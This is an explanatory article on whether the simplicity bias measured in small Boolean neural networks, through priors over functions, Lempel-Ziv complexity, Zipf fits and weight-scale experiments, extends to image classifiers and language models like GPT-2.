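# Does the simplicity bias measured in small Boolean networks hold for image and language models?

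## What the prior over functions is, and what is being extrapolated

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "cat". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. Simplicity bias, as a group of physicists at Oxford used the term in 2018, is something a network has before any training. If someone draws all its weights at random, the resulting function is far more likely to be a given simple one than a given complicated one. The group's most direct measurements come from networks small enough that one can count the functions. Researchers have since applied the conclusion to image classifiers and large language models, whose functions nobody can count.

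### The puzzle behind the idea

Interest in this bias comes from a puzzle about generalisation, the ability of a trained network to give right answers on inputs outside its training set. Modern networks usually have many more parameters than training examples. According to classical statistics, a model that flexible can fit the noise in its data along with the pattern and then predict badly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how flexible these networks are. Standard image networks easily fitted random labels, even when noise replaced the training images. The networks can therefore memorise meaningless data, yet they still do well on new images when trained on true labels.

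Suppose a network that sorts images into two classes labels every training image correctly. On 1,000 new test images, it could still produce any of 2^1000 (about 10^301) patterns of labels, all equally compatible with the training set. Only one pattern is entirely right, and the great majority are no more accurate than random guessing. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ask why networks arrive at the tiny subset that generalises. Whatever leads them there is called inductive bias.

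One candidate is the training algorithm. Nearly all networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and changes the weights slightly in that direction. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe a bias of SGD itself as the prevailing explanation. The Oxford group's candidate is the way weights translate into functions, which is already in place before training.

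### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) called this translation the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The map takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function f that the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes θ but not the network's outputs.

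Now draw θ at random from some fixed distribution. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the network then computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[network with weights θ computes f] · p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the integral gives the share of weight space that produces f. The larger this share, the higher the function's prior. The prior depends on both the architecture and the distribution of weights. This distribution is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, whose standard deviation (up to a factor for the width of the layer) is the weight scale, σ_w.

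Boolean functions make all this concrete. They take a few inputs that are each 0 or 1 and return a single 0 or 1. With three inputs there are 8 possible input patterns, so a truth table with 8 entries describes the function completely, and if one always lists the patterns in the same order, the entries form a string of 8 bits. There are 2^8 = 256 such strings and therefore 256 functions. Three of them:

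| Function | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Copy the first input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| An irregular function | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

If random weights produced every function equally often, each of the 256 functions would appear on average once in 256 draws. Simplicity bias means that the functions in the top rows appear much more often than the one in the bottom row. With n inputs, a truth table has 2^n entries and there are 2^(2^n) possible functions, so seven inputs give 128 entries and about 3 × 10^38 functions.

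### Measuring simplicity

The last column of the table can be explained using Kolmogorov complexity, K, the standard theoretical measure of simplicity. The K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to quote them in full. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, which matters little for long strings but more for short ones.

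Simple strings are rare because there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function chosen uniformly at random nearly always has close to the maximum complexity.

No algorithm can compute K for every string, so every experiment uses a proxy. For Boolean functions, the usual proxy is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis adapted from a 1976 compression method in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (2018). The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. Anything left at the end counts as a last piece. "Copy the first input" becomes three pieces (0, 0001, 111), and the irregular function becomes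 five (0, 1, 10, 001, 0). The complexity is the average count for the string and its reversal, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the length, which is 3 here. For constant strings, the complexity is just the logarithm.

The proxy has visible flaws at this size. "Copy the second input" gives 00110011, which splits into four pieces and scores 12, although it is just "copy the first input" with the inputs renamed. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the table affects the score, and judge the effect negligible when the order is simple. They also tried other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and its sensitivity, which counts how often changing one input changes the output. These measures correlate with one another but pick up different regularities, and they leave open which best captures those in real data.

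### The bound

The theoretical claim linking probability to simplicity is an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

The probability that a random network computes f has an upper bound that falls exponentially as f gets more complex. Here K(f) is the chosen proxy for complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of about 1,000.

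Dingle and colleagues derived the bound for input-output maps in general, with examples ranging from RNA folding to a model of financial trading. They argue that anyone who knows the map can list all its outputs with their probabilities and assign shorter code words to likelier outputs. An output of probability P gets a code word of about 1 − log₂ P bits. The code word and the map together identify the output, so a likely output always has a short description given the map. If the map itself is simple to describe, the output also has a short description without the map. Applying the bound to neural networks depends on several assumptions, including that the map is simple to describe.

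The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can also be rare. It also doesn't determine whether a typical random network computes a simple or a complex function, because complex functions are so much more numerous. That depends on the prior over complexity, P(K), which is the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K. Where individual probabilities are close to the bound, P(K) behaves like 2^K · 2^(−aK), the number of functions times the probability of each. At a = 1 the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. At a = 0.8 most random draws are complex, even though any one simple function is still far likelier than any one complex function. Mingard and colleagues (2025) rely heavily on this cancellation and argue that a slightly weaker bias would leave a network prone to overfitting. Evidence that a large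 model has some simplicity bias would therefore fall well short of what their explanation requires.

### Adding data: the posterior

A prior involves no data. Conditioning on a training set S gives the posterior, P(f|S), which assigns zero probability to every function that gets any training example wrong and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. The probabilities of the remaining functions have the same ratios to each other as in the prior.

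In the three-input case, a training set might show four of the eight rows: 000 and 001 give 0, and 100 and 101 give 1. Sixteen functions fit, one for each way of filling in the other four rows, and "copy the first input" is among them. A learner with no preference picks it one time in sixteen and gets each unseen row right half the time, whatever the true rule is. Suppose instead that the learner gives this function fifty times the prior probability of each of the other fifteen (an invented figure). Its posterior probability is then 50/65, or about 77%. This bias makes the learner much more likely to find the true rule from four examples if that rule is to copy the first input, but less likely if it is one of the fifteen irregular ones.

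One can sample from the posterior by drawing random weights until a network fits S. This guess-and-check procedure becomes infeasible as the training set grows, because the chance that a random network fits it shrinks so fast. The main way around this is the Gaussian-process limit. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is a sum of many small random contributions. As the width goes to infinity, the outputs for any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture and the weight scale determine how strongly the outputs for any two inputs are correlated. If a positive output means class 1 and a negative one class 0, the prior of a labelling is the probability that the Gaussian produces that pattern of signs, so there is no need to sample weights.

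Researchers approximate the sign-pattern probability because real networks have finite width and the probability has no convenient exact formula for large sets of inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared two such approximations on sets of 1,000 inputs and found log-probabilities within about 10% of each other. That difference is small relative to the whole prior, which spans many orders of magnitude. But for a single labelling with a natural log-probability of −300, a 10% difference changes the probability by a factor of about 10^13.

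### Three claims under one name

People who cite simplicity bias as the reason deep learning works are usually asserting three things at once:

1. Networks with random weights favour simple functions.
2. Training inherits that preference.
3. The preference explains why trained networks generalise.

The claim about random networks is only about P(f). It involves no training and no data beyond a set of inputs, and one can test it by sampling.

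The claim about training compares two distributions, and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines both. One is the posterior just described, and the other is the probability that SGD, started from random weights and stopped once it fits S, arrives at f. If the two roughly agree, the prior largely determines which of the functions that fit S training finds, and SGD is mainly a faster way of finding what guess-and-check would have found. If they differ a lot, SGD contributes a bias of its own, and measurements on random networks no longer predict what trained ones do. The 2018 paper assumed rough agreement for its main calculations, offered some evidence from its small network, and said that the question needed much more work. It is still in dispute. Pakman and colleagues start from two recent experiments that gave opposite answers on whether randomly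 sampled networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones.

The claim about generalisation also requires the tasks people care about to be simple by the same measure by which the network is biased. The 2020 paper calls it "a widely held assumption" that simple functions generalise well. The assumption is reasonable for many tasks, but it can't hold for all. A University of Oxford commentary on the 2025 paper points out that a simplicity-biased network does no better than random guessing when averaged over every possible Boolean target. Even on simple tasks, this bias might account for most of a network's success or only the first part, with the rest due to features that SGD finds in the data.

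The term "simplicity bias" is used loosely, which makes it easy to confuse different claims. The literature review in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) uses it for findings about transformers, the architecture behind current language models. These include findings that large pretrained models rely on shortcuts in simple reasoning tasks and that BERT-type models learn simple functions first. Both findings concern trained models or the course of training, and either could be true of a network whose random initial state had no bias toward simple functions.

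### The extrapolation

Direct counting supports the first claim for networks with about seven binary inputs, but the claim is often stated far more broadly. The Oxford commentary says the result helps explain the networks "that power modern AI". *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites it as a claim about neural networks in general, and *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, a paper on evolution, lists deep networks with RNA and protein structures as systems known to show the bias.

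Nobody can write down the truth table of even a modest image classifier, because an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^784 possible values, about 10^236. Researchers instead take "the function" to be the network's labels on a sample of perhaps 1,000 images, and they often replace Lempel-Ziv complexity with the critical sample ratio (CSR), the share of those images that lie close to a boundary where the label changes. Language models differ even more from the Boolean networks. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 make about 10^47 possible inputs, and the output for each is a probability for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single bit. What counts as one function, and what counts as a simple one, therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choices.

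Mingard and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, though simplicity bias at initialisation may also play an important part.

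## Counting functions on seven binary inputs

Even with seven binary inputs, the 2^128 possible functions are far too many to count one by one. Researchers can count how often random networks produce the most common ones. Everything said about the rest is inferred, including some of the best-known numbers in this literature.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers in total. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. They checked that this network can express almost all functions of seven bits, so any skew in the results would not simply be due to functions it cannot express.

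The group drew every weight of a network at random, fed in all 128 input patterns, and recorded the 128 output bits. The share of networks that produce a particular output string is the estimate of P(f) for the function f that the string represents. The group drew 10^10 networks from one weight distribution and 10^7 from each of several others, some Gaussian and some uniform, with different spreads.

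Some functions came up repeatedly, which shows that the network has a strong bias of some kind. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of even one repeat among 10^10 draws would be about 10^−19. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed, and the choice of weight distribution barely changed the curve.

To test whether the frequent functions are also the simple ones, the group plotted each function's frequency in a sample of 10^8 draws against its Lempel-Ziv complexity. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The plot leaves out functions that appeared only once, because one appearance in 10^8 draws gives an estimate of 10^−8 however rare the function is. When the group overlaid samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws, the rarest functions in the smaller samples had visibly inflated probabilities. The plot is therefore good evidence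 about frequent functions but provides little evidence about the rest.

Increasing the depth from no hidden layers to two produced more high-complexity functions in samples of 10^6 draws, probably because the network could express more functions. Adding layers beyond two shifted the samples back toward lower complexity.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the small network and found that its error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target function. On truly random targets, it did no better than a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data, and sometimes it did worse. Ordinary SGD often failed to fit the training data on these tasks, so the group used advSGD, a variant that repeatedly trains on the examples the network currently gets wrong.

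They then compared how often advSGD found each function with the posterior probability implied by the prior. The training data covered 118 of the 128 rows, so 2^10 = 1,024 functions fit it. With a Gaussian-process approximation at a weight scale of 10, the two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. At a weight scale of 1, the correlation was significantly worse. The agreement therefore depends on the weight scale, which the experimenters chose, and it was measured on a task with only ten outputs left to predict.

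### The Zipf fit

The ranked frequencies follow a simple formula. If r is a function's rank, with r = 1 for the most frequent, then

P(r) = 1 / (ln(2^128) · r)

This is Zipf's law, best known from word counts, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. The constant in front makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … over N terms is roughly ln N, and here N is 2^128, so the constant is 1/88.7 and the formula has no adjustable parameters.

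The formula gives the top-ranked function a probability of 1/88.7, or about 1.1% of all random networks. The function at rank 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 90,000, and the last function, at rank 3.4 × 10^38, has a probability of about 3 × 10^−41. The first and last probabilities differ by a factor of 2^128, which is where the paper's "39 orders of magnitude" comes from.

Most of that range is extrapolation. In 10^10 draws, the lowest possible nonzero frequency is 10^−10, so the sample can show at most ten orders of magnitude, or about eight if the most frequent function appears in about 1% of draws. The remaining thirty or so orders depend on the line staying straight.

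The formula also implies that the experiment reached only a small part of the prior. A function with probability 10^−10 has rank 1.1 × 10^8, and the more probable functions together hold about a fifth of the total probability. The other four-fifths belongs to functions that would each appear less than once, on average, in a sample of 10^10. If the fit is right where there are data, this remaining 80% must be spread over at least several billion functions, because each has a probability of around 10^−10 or less. But several billion is far below 10^38, and the sample can't show whether the line bends between them.

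The formula is also slightly off at the top ranks. If the output weights are as likely to be positive as negative, flipping their signs turns any function into its opposite, so "always 0" and "always 1" must be equally likely. But the formula makes rank 1 twice as likely as rank 2. It describes the trend across ranks, not the probability of any particular function.

### How much of the bias is a preference for constant answers

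A truth table can be simple because it is nearly all zeros or nearly all ones. In *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) asked how much of the bias this accounts for. They looked at t, the number of ones in the truth table, and started with the simplest network, the perceptron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive.

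They proved that if the weights are as likely to be positive as negative and the perceptron has no added constant, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has exactly the same probability, 2^−n. The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Two inputs are enough to see how it works. Say the first weight is the larger in size:

- Both weights positive: the patterns 01, 10 and 11 all give a positive sum, so t = 3.
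- First positive, second negative: 10 and 11 do, so t = 2.
- First negative, second positive: only 01 does, so t = 1.
- Both negative: none does, so t = 0.

Each combination of signs has probability 1/4 and gives a different t. The same holds for any number of inputs.

A uniform t is a strong bias, because the great majority of seven-bit functions have close to 64 ones. A function picked uniformly at random has 32 or fewer ones with a probability below one in 100 million, compared with 33/128, or 26%, for the random perceptron. "Always 0" alone has probability 1/128, and the seven functions with a single 1 that a perceptron can express share another 1/128.

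Mingard and colleagues' theorem also proves that the perceptron's map is biased, which the argument behind the upper bound on P(f) doesn't establish. That argument only shows which functions a map will favour if it is biased. A perceptron can't express many functions, including "exactly one of these two inputs is 1", so the theorem covers only a simple starting case.

For deeper networks, they proved in the infinite-width limit that adding ReLU layers makes truth tables more lopsided on average, with mostly 0s or mostly 1s. With very many layers, nearly every random network computes one of the two constant functions. They found one exception to this preference for lopsided tables. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without an added constant always outputs 1 for exactly half of the possible inputs. The preference quickly returned as they added layers.

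The 2018 plot therefore partly reflects a preference for near-constant answers, which is not much use on a task where both classes are equally common. But the bias also appears among balanced functions. Of the perceptron functions with exactly 64 ones, the seven most probable each copy one of the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained a slightly smaller network using only targets with 64 ones, and its error still rose with the target's complexity. Within a fixed t, however, the strength of the preference for simple functions depends on how the weights are drawn. The 2019 experiments found a weaker preference with uniform weights than with Gaussian ones.

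### Weakening the bias on purpose

This evidence is all correlational. Simplicity-biased networks generalise well on simple targets, but some other property of the same networks could be responsible. Testing this requires networks that differ in their simplicity bias and in as little else as possible. ReLU networks don't offer that, because doubling all their weights multiplies the output by a positive number. Apart from the effect of any added constants, this doesn't change the output's sign, so the function barely changes.

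In their paper on the inbuilt Occam's razor, Mingard and colleagues (2025) instead used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A tanh unit is close to linear when its weights are small and behaves more like a switch when they are large. With large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until two patterns that differ in one bit can produce unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. The group built networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units, varied the weight scale σ_w from 1 to 8, and took 10^8 random draws to estimate the prior.

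At σ_w = 1, the prior looked much like that of a ReLU network. As σ_w rose, the bias toward simple functions weakened steadily but never disappeared in this range. The group then trained the networks with advSGD on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random starts for each target. On the simpler targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made far more errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 networks learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

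Changing the weight scale changes the bias, and generalisation changes with it. This is the best evidence in the Boolean work that the prior partly explains generalisation. It isn't conclusive, because σ_w also sets where training starts and how gradients pass through the layers. The dependence on weight scale also limits the 2018 claim. The choice of weight distribution made little difference for the small ReLU network, but the bias in tanh networks depends heavily on it, so simplicity bias can't be a property of neural networks in general. The 2019 paper mentions settings deep in the chaotic regime where the prior seems to be uniform.

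### Why a bias of 10^25 is too weak

The σ_w = 8 networks generalise badly, although they are still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025) estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times more likely than the average function in these networks. Even a bias this strong need not mean that a network's function is nearly always simple.

Giving each simple function a higher probability than any particular complex one would not by itself make a network likely to produce a simple function, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The relevant measure is the prior over complexity, P(K), which is the total probability of all functions with complexity K.

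An idealised model makes the sizes concrete. Suppose there are 128 levels of complexity, from 0 to 127, with 2^K functions at level K, which adds up to almost exactly 2^128. Suppose also that each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−aK). Then:

| a | Probability of the simplest function | Ratio to the average function | Share of draws in the ten most complex levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 3 × 10^36 | 8% |
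| 2/3 | 4 × 10^−14 | 10^25 | 90% |
| 0 (no bias) | 3 × 10^−39 | 1 | 99.9% |

At a = 1, the number of functions grows with K as fast as the probability of each one falls, so every level gets 1/128 of the draws. Mingard and colleagues (2025) explain the nearly flat P(K) they measured at σ_w = 1 this way. Zipf's law gives the same result. If the ranking by probability is also a ranking by simplicity, the functions at level K occupy the ranks from about 2^K to 2^(K+1), and their total probability under the law is ln 2 / ln(2^128), or 1/128.

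A flat P(K) also means that a typical random network doesn't compute an especially simple function, even at σ_w = 1. In the model, half of all draws land in the upper half of the complexity range. The bias gives simple functions a non-negligible probability, whereas uniform sampling would almost never produce them.

The middle row has about the same ratio as the σ_w = 8 networks. The simplest function is 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but nine in ten draws land in the ten most complex levels. Seeing the simplest function once would take around 10^13 draws. The experiment used 10^8, so the figure of 10^25 is an extrapolation.

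Overfitting follows once training data come in. Suppose the target is at level 40 and the training set has 64 rows. A function unrelated to the target matches all 64 labels by chance with probability 2^−64, about 5 × 10^−20. Nearly all of the prior belongs to unrelated functions, so the ones that match by chance have a combined prior of about 5 × 10^−20. With a = 1, the target's prior is 2^−47, or 7 × 10^−15, which is about 130,000 times their combined prior. With a = 2/3, the target's prior is only 3.5 × 10^−22, and their combined prior is about 155 times larger. In that case, the network fits every training example but gets about half of the unseen rows right. Real cases are less clear-cut because functions that nearly match the target can also fit the training data, and they would get most unseen rows right.

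An experiment that capped complexity fits this picture. Using 100 training rows, the group discarded every function above a chosen complexity and measured the error as they raised the cap. For a learner that picks uniformly among fitting functions, the error rose linearly with the cap. For the σ_w = 1 network, it hardly changed once the cap was above the target's complexity, because the network wasn't learning the more complex functions that a higher cap allowed. In 10,000 samples, the functions the σ_w = 1 network learned all had a Lempel-Ziv complexity of about 70 or less, while those the σ_w = 8 network learned were all at or above that level.

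The group also tried to predict what training would find without running it. They multiplied the measured P(K) by a term for how well functions of each complexity can fit the data, averaged over the five functions with the lowest error at that complexity. The prediction matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that advSGD found, for three targets, several training set sizes and both weight scales. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. This is an impressive result for such a crude formula, but it only covers how complex the solutions are, and two methods can find equally complex solutions while favouring different functions.

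### Formulas in place of compressed strings

Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined without reference to networks, and renaming the inputs can change a function's score. More recent work on Boolean functions replaces it with a measure read directly from the network's weights. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, and Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), sets it out in full.

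The measure uses disjunctive normal form (DNF), a standard way to write a Boolean function as an OR of ANDs. A function's complexity is the number of inputs in its shortest DNF formula, counting repeats. "Copy the first input" and "copy the second input" each score 1, and the constant functions score 0. The irregular three-input function from the table in the first section outputs 1 for 001, 010 and 110. Its shortest formula is "(not x₁ and not x₂ and x₃) or (x₂ and not x₃)", so it scores 5.

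Mingard then defines a network that is such a formula. Each hidden unit computes one AND, and each first-layer weight is −1 (the input must be 0), 0 (the input is ignored) or 1 (the input must be 1). The output unit computes the OR of the hidden units, with an optional "not" in front. A function's complexity is the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights needed to produce it.

With four inputs there are only 65,536 functions, and 10^8 random draws produced all but 631 of them. The seven-input experiments could never come close to that coverage because there are far more possible functions. Constant functions appeared most often, and any given function with a short formula was generally much more likely to appear than one with a long formula.

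But functions with only a few ones in their truth table were much more likely than parity functions of the same complexity, so complexity alone did not determine probability. (A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the chosen inputs are 1.) The thesis derives how this gap grows with the number of inputs, n. The exponent in the probability grows roughly as (4/3)^n for a function with a fixed number of ones, but as 2^(n−1) for parity on a fixed number of inputs. The bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b) assumes the same slope a for every function. It can still hold as an upper limit, but in this network no single slope predicts the probabilities, and some simple functions are extremely rare.

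Whether parity on all seven inputs counts as simple depends on the measure. It is simple by Kolmogorov's standard, because a short program can add up the inputs and check whether the total is odd. However, its shortest OR of ANDs has 64 clauses of seven terms each, or 448 terms in all, the maximum for seven inputs. Mingard found that the discrete network never learned parity above chance level, and that more training data made its test accuracy worse. A bias toward functions that are simple for this network can therefore work against functions that a programmer would call simple.

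The training experiments add weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights and that the earlier experiments left out. In the discrete network, this effectively penalises formula length and multiplies the posterior of each function by roughly e^(−λK), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.01, the network generalised much better on parity functions of up to four inputs and in some cases found the exact shortest formula. Part of the simplicity of trained networks can therefore come from how they are trained, in addition to the prior.

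It is doubtful how far this carries over to ordinary networks. Gradient descent can't train weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1, so the main experiments used a method that proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them. The discrete network's prior is also odd, because it makes functions that copy one input extremely unlikely. To copy the first input, nearly all of the network's 64 or more hidden units must include that input with the right sign. With 64 units, the probability of that is about (1/3)^64, or 3 × 10^−31. In the perceptron, the functions that copy one input were the most likely of all functions that output 1 for 64 of the 128 possible inputs.

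In one chapter of the thesis, Mingard also argues that Zipf's law describes the priors of successful learning machines in general, and that a prior that falls off more slowly than Zipf's law guarantees some error on unseen data. The paper behind that chapter was unpublished when he submitted the thesis in October 2025.

### Where counting stops

Going beyond seven inputs gets hard quickly. There are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible functions on eight inputs and 2^1024 (about 10^308) on ten. The obstacle is that a function has to appear in the sample more than once for its frequency to be informative. The large number of possible functions isn't an obstacle in itself, since the 2018 experiment got useful results from a sample that covered almost none of them.

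The Zipf formula predicts when that stops happening. For n inputs, the most frequent function has probability 1/(2^n · ln 2), which is 1.1% for seven inputs, 0.14% for ten and about one in 700,000 for twenty. At 34 inputs it falls below 10^−10, so even this function would appear less than once on average in a sample of ten billion networks. Each draw would also require evaluating the network on 17 billion input patterns. These probabilities assume that the bias stays as strong as it was at seven inputs, which is what one would want to check.

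Real inputs are far beyond that point. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. That allows 256^3072 images, or about 10^7398. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes about 10^4814 possible full-length contexts. These inputs correspond to the 128 rows of the truth table, and the number of ways to sort the images into two classes is 2 raised to the power 10^7398.

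P(K) is easier to apply to other settings than P(f), because one can build a histogram of the complexities of random networks even if no function appears twice. But the histogram alone doesn't reveal the bias. On seven bits, a flat P(K) indicates a bias toward simple functions because the number of functions with complexity K is known to grow as 2^K. With other inputs and complexity measures, one would need to know how many functions there are at each level of complexity to infer the slope of P(f) from the histogram.

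## Arguments for and against scaling the Boolean result up

Nobody can count functions on realistic inputs, so applying the Boolean result to large networks takes an argument that size makes no difference. A network can be large in several ways, and most arguments cover only some of them. The largest version of GPT-2 differs from the Boolean networks in at least five:

| | Boolean experiments | Largest GPT-2 |
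|---|---|---|
| Width | 40 units per layer | 1,600 units |
| Depth | mostly 2 or 10 hidden layers | 48 blocks of several layers each |
| Input | 7 bits | up to 1,024 tokens |
| Output | 1 bit | a probability for each of 50,257 tokens |
| Architecture | fully connected | transformer |

Defenders of the extrapolation rely on the upper bound on P(f), the behaviour of infinitely wide networks, and an analogy with magnetism. All three support extrapolating to wider networks fairly well, but it is much harder to use them to justify extrapolating to more inputs.

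### What the bound needs, and what it leaves open

Nothing in the bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b) refers to the number of weights. The network enters only through the constants a and b. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that once a network can express all the functions, adding parameters should hardly change P(f), and they expect larger networks to show the same exponential bias. They list five conditions, taken from Dingle and colleagues' work on input-output maps in general:

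- The map is simple, meaning that its description is much shorter than that of a typical output.
- The map is redundant. There are many more weight settings than functions, so some functions can have more settings than others.
- There are many possible functions.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π. Short programs generate these, but practical proxies score them as complex.

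They call the last condition perhaps the least understood.

The formal argument requires the map from weights to functions to be simple compared with the functions it produces, and this condition gets easier to meet as inputs are added. A program for the map reads the weights, places them in the architecture and evaluates the network on every input. Its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, n, whereas a typical function of n inputs takes 2^n bits to describe. At seven inputs that is 128 bits, or sixteen characters of text, which is too short to specify a neural network in most programming languages. The formal argument is therefore weakest at the size researchers have tested most directly.

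This reasoning assumes that the function is a full truth table. In image experiments, the function is usually a list of labels for a sample of images, so the description of the map has to include the images. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up about 25 million bits uncompressed, while their labels in two classes take up at most 1,000 bits, so the map is far more complex than its outputs. The bound still works if K(f) means the length of the shortest program that prints the labels *when given the images*, but this changes what counts as simple. Labelling each image by whether it is brighter than average is simple in this sense, although the resulting labels could look random.

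Redundancy is also harder to maintain with larger inputs. The small Boolean network has about 2,000 weights for a table of 128 rows and can express almost every function. A network with 784 binary inputs and two hidden layers of 784 units has about 1.2 million weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are about 2^(39 million) weight settings but 2^(2^784) possible functions. Nearly all of those functions have probability zero because the network can't express them, whatever its bias. Considering only the labels of 1,000 images restores the redundancy but introduces the complication just described.

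A more basic problem, which Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, is that the bound doesn't establish that any bias exists. A map that ignored the architecture and took the truth table from the signs of the first 128 weights would have no bias, because it would give every function a probability of 2^−128. This map would be simple, nonlinear and highly redundant, and it would still satisfy the bound with a = 1 and a small b, because no function of seven inputs has a complexity much above 128 bits.

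Valle Pérez and colleagues add that, according to statistical lower bounds, the outputs produced by random sampling usually lie close to the upper bound. This also holds for the imaginary map. Nearly every draw produces a function with a complexity near 128, whose probability is about as high as the bound allows. Simple functions lie far below the bound, but random sampling almost never produces them.

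The same paper gives an example of how a preference for simple functions can become inadequate as the input grows. Before deep learning, many methods relied on kernels, formulas for how strongly the outputs at two inputs should be correlated. The Gaussian kernel makes outputs similar for inputs within some distance λ of each other and nearly independent for distant inputs. A d-dimensional space of unit volume contains about (1/λ)^d regions of that size, each able to have its own label. With λ = 1/2, there are 128 regions in seven dimensions and about a million in twenty. The kernel favors smooth functions in both cases, but in twenty dimensions it spreads most of its prior over about 2^1,000,000 functions, so a learner would need examples from a large share of the regions.

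The simplicity-bias bound applies across widths, depths and architectures as long as they have short descriptions, but it does not determine how strong the bias is, which has to be measured. Valle Pérez and colleagues conclude that Gaussian kernels are not biased enough in high dimensions. Deep networks may avoid this problem, but the bound gives no reason to expect that, because a Gaussian kernel also has a short description.

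### What infinitely wide networks can settle

Another argument is that if a network with layers of 40 units already behaves like its infinite-width limit, a Gaussian process, making it wider should change little. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled 10 million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 ReLU units. They recorded how each network labelled ten handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and compared the frequency of each labelling with its frequency under the corresponding Gaussian process. The frequencies agreed extremely well, although ten images allow only 1,024 labellings in two classes.

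In a related comparison on the seven-input problem, Mingard and colleagues (2025) trained their small network with a squared-error loss, for which the Gaussian-process posterior can be calculated exactly. The results closely matched that posterior. They conclude that the size of the network "is not an important factor" for the question they are asking. In an appendix to the preprint, they add that infinitely wide networks also reproduce differences between architectures. For instance, on standard image sets, an infinitely wide convolutional network (the classic design for images) outperforms an infinitely wide fully connected one.

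This is good evidence that the bias does not come from using only 40 units per layer. Researchers have also derived the infinite-width limit for several architectures, including convolutional ones. But taking the width to infinity does not change the number of inputs, and each number of inputs has its own Gaussian process with its own prior over functions. So even if 40-unit and infinitely wide networks agree at seven inputs, we can't infer how the prior at seven inputs compares with the prior at 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

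The usual infinite-width limit also leaves out feature learning. Training a finite network changes how similarly its hidden layers respond to two inputs, so the network can come to treat two photographs of dogs as alike. In the limit, those similarities stay fixed. Mingard and colleagues consider this secondary. They argue that feature learning can't be the main reason flexible networks generalise at all, because infinitely wide networks generalise reasonably well even though they could also memorise their training data. They don't claim to explain what makes one good network better than another. This defence is fair, but it narrows the claim considerably. They also write that feature learning probably has an important part in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets, which are what current AI systems learn from.

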